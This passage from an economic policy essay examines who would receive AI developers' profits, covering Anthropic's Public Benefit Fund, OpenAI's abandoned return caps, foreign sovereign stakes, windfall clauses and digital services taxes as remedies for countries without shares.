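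In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis illustrates the difference with Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Musk offered so much money that the directors' duty to shareholders required them to sell, whatever they thought of him as an owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have turned him down. Similarly, Anthropic's directors could delay a dangerous model, refuse a profitable contract or sell cheaply to poor countries.

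The law doesn't specify how much profit directors must give up, and it sets no clear limit on how much they may. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told the Associated Press that the real test will come when the public benefit "becomes costly". A foreign fund therefore can't tell in advance how much of its profit directors might give up for the mission.

Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund has a more definite claim on the company's value. In October 2026 Anthropic committed 5 percent of its shares to the fund, and the board may add another 2 percent each time the company's value rises by 50 percent above a set baseline, according to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026). If the baseline were $1.5 trillion, each 50 percent rise built on the last, and the board approved every addition, the fund would own 17 percent of Anthropic by the time the company was worth $17 trillion. Another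 holder's 1 percent stake would have shrunk to about 0.87 percent.

The fund might make large donations or "direct distributions to specific populations". These could reach people in countries that hold no shares, if Anthropic chose to spend the money there.

### If machines could do all the work

The economist Philip Trammell and the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel expect owners of capital to receive almost all income once machines can do every job. They use "capital" to mean everything productive besides labour, such as buildings, chips and robots. In rich countries, owners of capital have historically received 20 to 40 percent of income and workers the rest.

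Trammell and Patel explain in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that the division of income between workers and owners of capital has stayed fairly stable because machines need people to use them. A third hammer is not much use to someone with two hands. As machines become plentiful, each one earns less and workers become more valuable. Robots that need no workers would end this pattern, because their owners could keep adding more without running short of people.

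If the world produces $120 trillion a year and capital's share is 35 percent, a country that owns 1 percent of the world's capital receives $420 billion. If capital's share rose to 100 percent, the same country would receive $1.2 trillion, even without economic growth. A country that lived mainly on wages would lose nearly all its income.

This requires almost complete automation. If people remained essential for some important goods and services, Trammell and Patel accept that wages might take a larger share of income. Albrecht (2026) notes in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* that many other assumptions are involved, including how fast equipment wears out. If a data centre needs new chips every few years, much of what it earns goes to replacing them.

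If a larger share of income went to capital, that also would not guarantee large profits at Anthropic or OpenAI. If several companies sold equally good models, most of the income might go to the owners of chips, power stations and land. Trammell and Patel expect young AI companies to do especially well, but they do not say which ones. A sovereign fund that wanted protection against falling wages would probably do better owning many kinds of companies than only AI developers.

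### Whether ownership would survive

Trammell and Patel's forecast matters to a shareholder only if courts still enforce property rights. In *Dos Capital*, a critical reply to their essay, Mowshowitz complains that economic arguments about AI often leave key assumptions unstated. OpenAI was unusually open about this assumption. It advised early investors to treat their money "in the spirit of a donation" and warned that it may be "difficult to know what role money will play in a post-AGI world".

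Money might matter less if machines made most goods nearly free. Worse, people might lose control of the AI systems that run the economy, and shareholders could then no longer enforce their claims.

Governments might also stop respecting property rights while still in control. They protect investors partly because they need capital, and they need workers to pay taxes and soldiers to fight. A government that could get capital, revenue and military force from AI would have less to lose by ignoring investors, and foreign investors can't vote against it. Voters who had lost their wages might demand very high taxes on capital. Trammell and Patel think a global, progressive tax on capital would be essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality.

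Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation does not establish that AI profits would reach shareholders. If money became worthless, government bonds would lose their value too, so investors can ignore that possibility when they choose between bonds and Anthropic. The risk that the U.S. government would seize only foreigners' shares also gives American investors no reason to bid less. GIC and MGX pay the same price as American buyers but take on this extra risk.

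Foreign shares are therefore most useful if AI earns enormous profits and American courts keep working much as they do now. That is quite possible, but it covers fewer futures than Trammell and Patel's argument about capital might suggest.

### OpenAI's abandoned cap on returns

In 2019, OpenAI began capping its investors' returns. First-round investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, and OpenAI expected to set lower caps for later investors. Anything above the caps would go to its nonprofit parent, whose mission is to benefit all of humanity.

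OpenAI's cap on investors' returns would have mattered only if the company became immensely profitable, which is when a country without shares would most need a claim on the profits. Such a country had no right to the nonprofit's money, but it was at least among the nonprofit's intended beneficiaries.

OpenAI removed the caps on investors' profits in its October 2025 reorganisation and gave investors ordinary stock. Sam Altman had argued that a cap made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not with many strong competitors. Competition does make profits large enough to reach the cap less likely, but this is a weak reason to remove it, because a cap that is never reached costs investors nothing.

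SoftBank and MGX gained when OpenAI removed its caps on investors' returns. If OpenAI eventually paid its owners $10 trillion, SoftBank's 13 percent stake would bring it $1.3 trillion. With a cap of ten times its $64.6 billion investment, SoftBank would have received $646 billion, and the nonprofit would have received the other $654 billion. The OpenAI Foundation still owns a large stake, but investors now keep most of the gains that the caps would have passed to it.

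### How far $100 billion would go

Suppose foreigners own 10 percent of developers that together earn $1 trillion a year after tax, about nine times what Apple earned in its 2025 financial year. If the companies paid out all their profits, foreign shareholders would receive $100 billion a year. The table compares this with what different groups of countries produce in a year, using rounded figures.

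| If the $100 billion went to | Their yearly output | Addition to output | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every country outside the United States | $90 trillion | 0.1% | $13 |
| Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Singapore and Qatar | $10 trillion | 1% | $400 |
| The UAE, Singapore and Qatar | $1.4 trillion | 7% | $5,000 |

The last row is an overestimate, because those three countries own only part of the foreign-held shares. But it shows why shares can be worthwhile for a small, rich state and make almost no difference to the world as a whole. To add even 1 percent to output outside the United States, the developers would have to earn $9 trillion a year, more than a quarter of U.S. output.

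The US government would collect more from AI developers' profits than foreign shareholders would. To earn $1 trillion after the 21 percent federal corporate tax, developers would need about $1.27 trillion in pre-tax profit. The tax would raise roughly $266 billion before any deductions.

Wages matter far more than dividends to most countries. If workers outside the United States receive about half of the $90 trillion, a 1 percent fall in their pay would cost them $450 billion, more than four times what foreign shareholders would gain.

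### Countries without stakes

Most of the known large foreign stakes belong to funds and companies in the seven economies in the table's second row, which have about 3 percent of the world's population. Even within these economies, some people would gain more than others. Singapore's government can spend up to half of the expected long-term real return on its reserves, so some of GIC's profit helps pay for public services. SoftBank's gains go to its shareholders, many of whom are not Japanese.

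No state fund from India, Indonesia, Brazil or Nigeria is among the known large holders. These countries could miss out on a share of the profits and also lose a way of catching up with rich countries. Trammell and Patel point out that poor countries have caught up by importing machines and know-how that make their underused workers more productive. If machines replace those workers, countries' relative incomes would stay roughly in proportion to the capital per person they started with. Countries with valuable natural resources might still catch up, and the data centres in the Gulf are an early example.

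A government could try to protect itself by buying shares now that Anthropic and SpaceX are listed. At Anthropic's offer price, a country that spent 1.5 percent of its yearly output on shares would be entitled to profits worth 1 percent of its output every year, if Anthropic came to earn $1 trillion a year and issued no more shares. This would protect one country well, but if every country outside the United States bought the same protection, together they would need 90 percent of Anthropic.

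### The windfall clause and other remedies

Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute proposed a different solution in 2020. Under their "windfall clause", an AI company would promise to give away part of its profits if they became extraordinarily large. A company might agree early because the promise costs little while such profits seem unlikely, and it could win goodwill from employees and the public.

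In one illustration, a company owes nothing on profits up to 0.1 percent of world output, 1 percent on profits between 0.1 and 1 percent, 20 percent on profits between 1 and 10 percent, and 50 percent on anything above that. With world output at $120 trillion, a company earning $1 trillion would give away $8.8 billion. One earning $5 trillion would give away about $771 billion, or more than $90 for every person in the world.

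The promise would be hard to enforce against a company that had become that rich. The company could shift profits to a related business outside the agreement, or its home government could tax the money first. The clause would also reduce what foreign shareholders receive, so Singapore would be paying for part of the donation.

No frontier developer had publicly signed a windfall clause by December 2026. The OpenAI Foundation's stake, Anthropic's fund and the Anthropic founders' pledge to give away 80 percent of their wealth set aside money for public purposes, but the donors choose the recipients, and no country has a right to be paid under these arrangements.

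Poorer countries could instead pool their money to buy shares. If 100 governments each contributed $100 million, they could buy about 0.67 percent of Anthropic at the offer price. If the company earned $1 trillion a year, each government would have a claim on $67 million of it. A pooled fund would spare each government the cost of choosing investments, but the United States could freeze the fund's shares as easily as MGX's.

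No such fund exists for AI developers. MacAskill's plan to reserve equity for all countries is still a proposal, and Bostrom's suggestion that donors buy shares for poor people would depend on their willingness to do so. A United Nations advisory body proposed a global AI fund in 2024, but that fund would provide computing and training, not buy shares.

Governments can also tax AI companies' local sales without owning a stake in the companies. Britain and France already tax some revenue of large digital companies and could extend these taxes to AI services. If customers outside the United States spent $1 trillion a year on AI, a 3 percent tax would raise $30 billion a year, though companies would probably raise prices to recover some of it. Countries would receive money according to how much AI they used, so the poorest would still get little. Smaller economies may also find such taxes hard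 to keep. Canada dropped its 3 percent digital tax in June 2025, a day before the first payments were due, after President Trump broke off trade talks over it.
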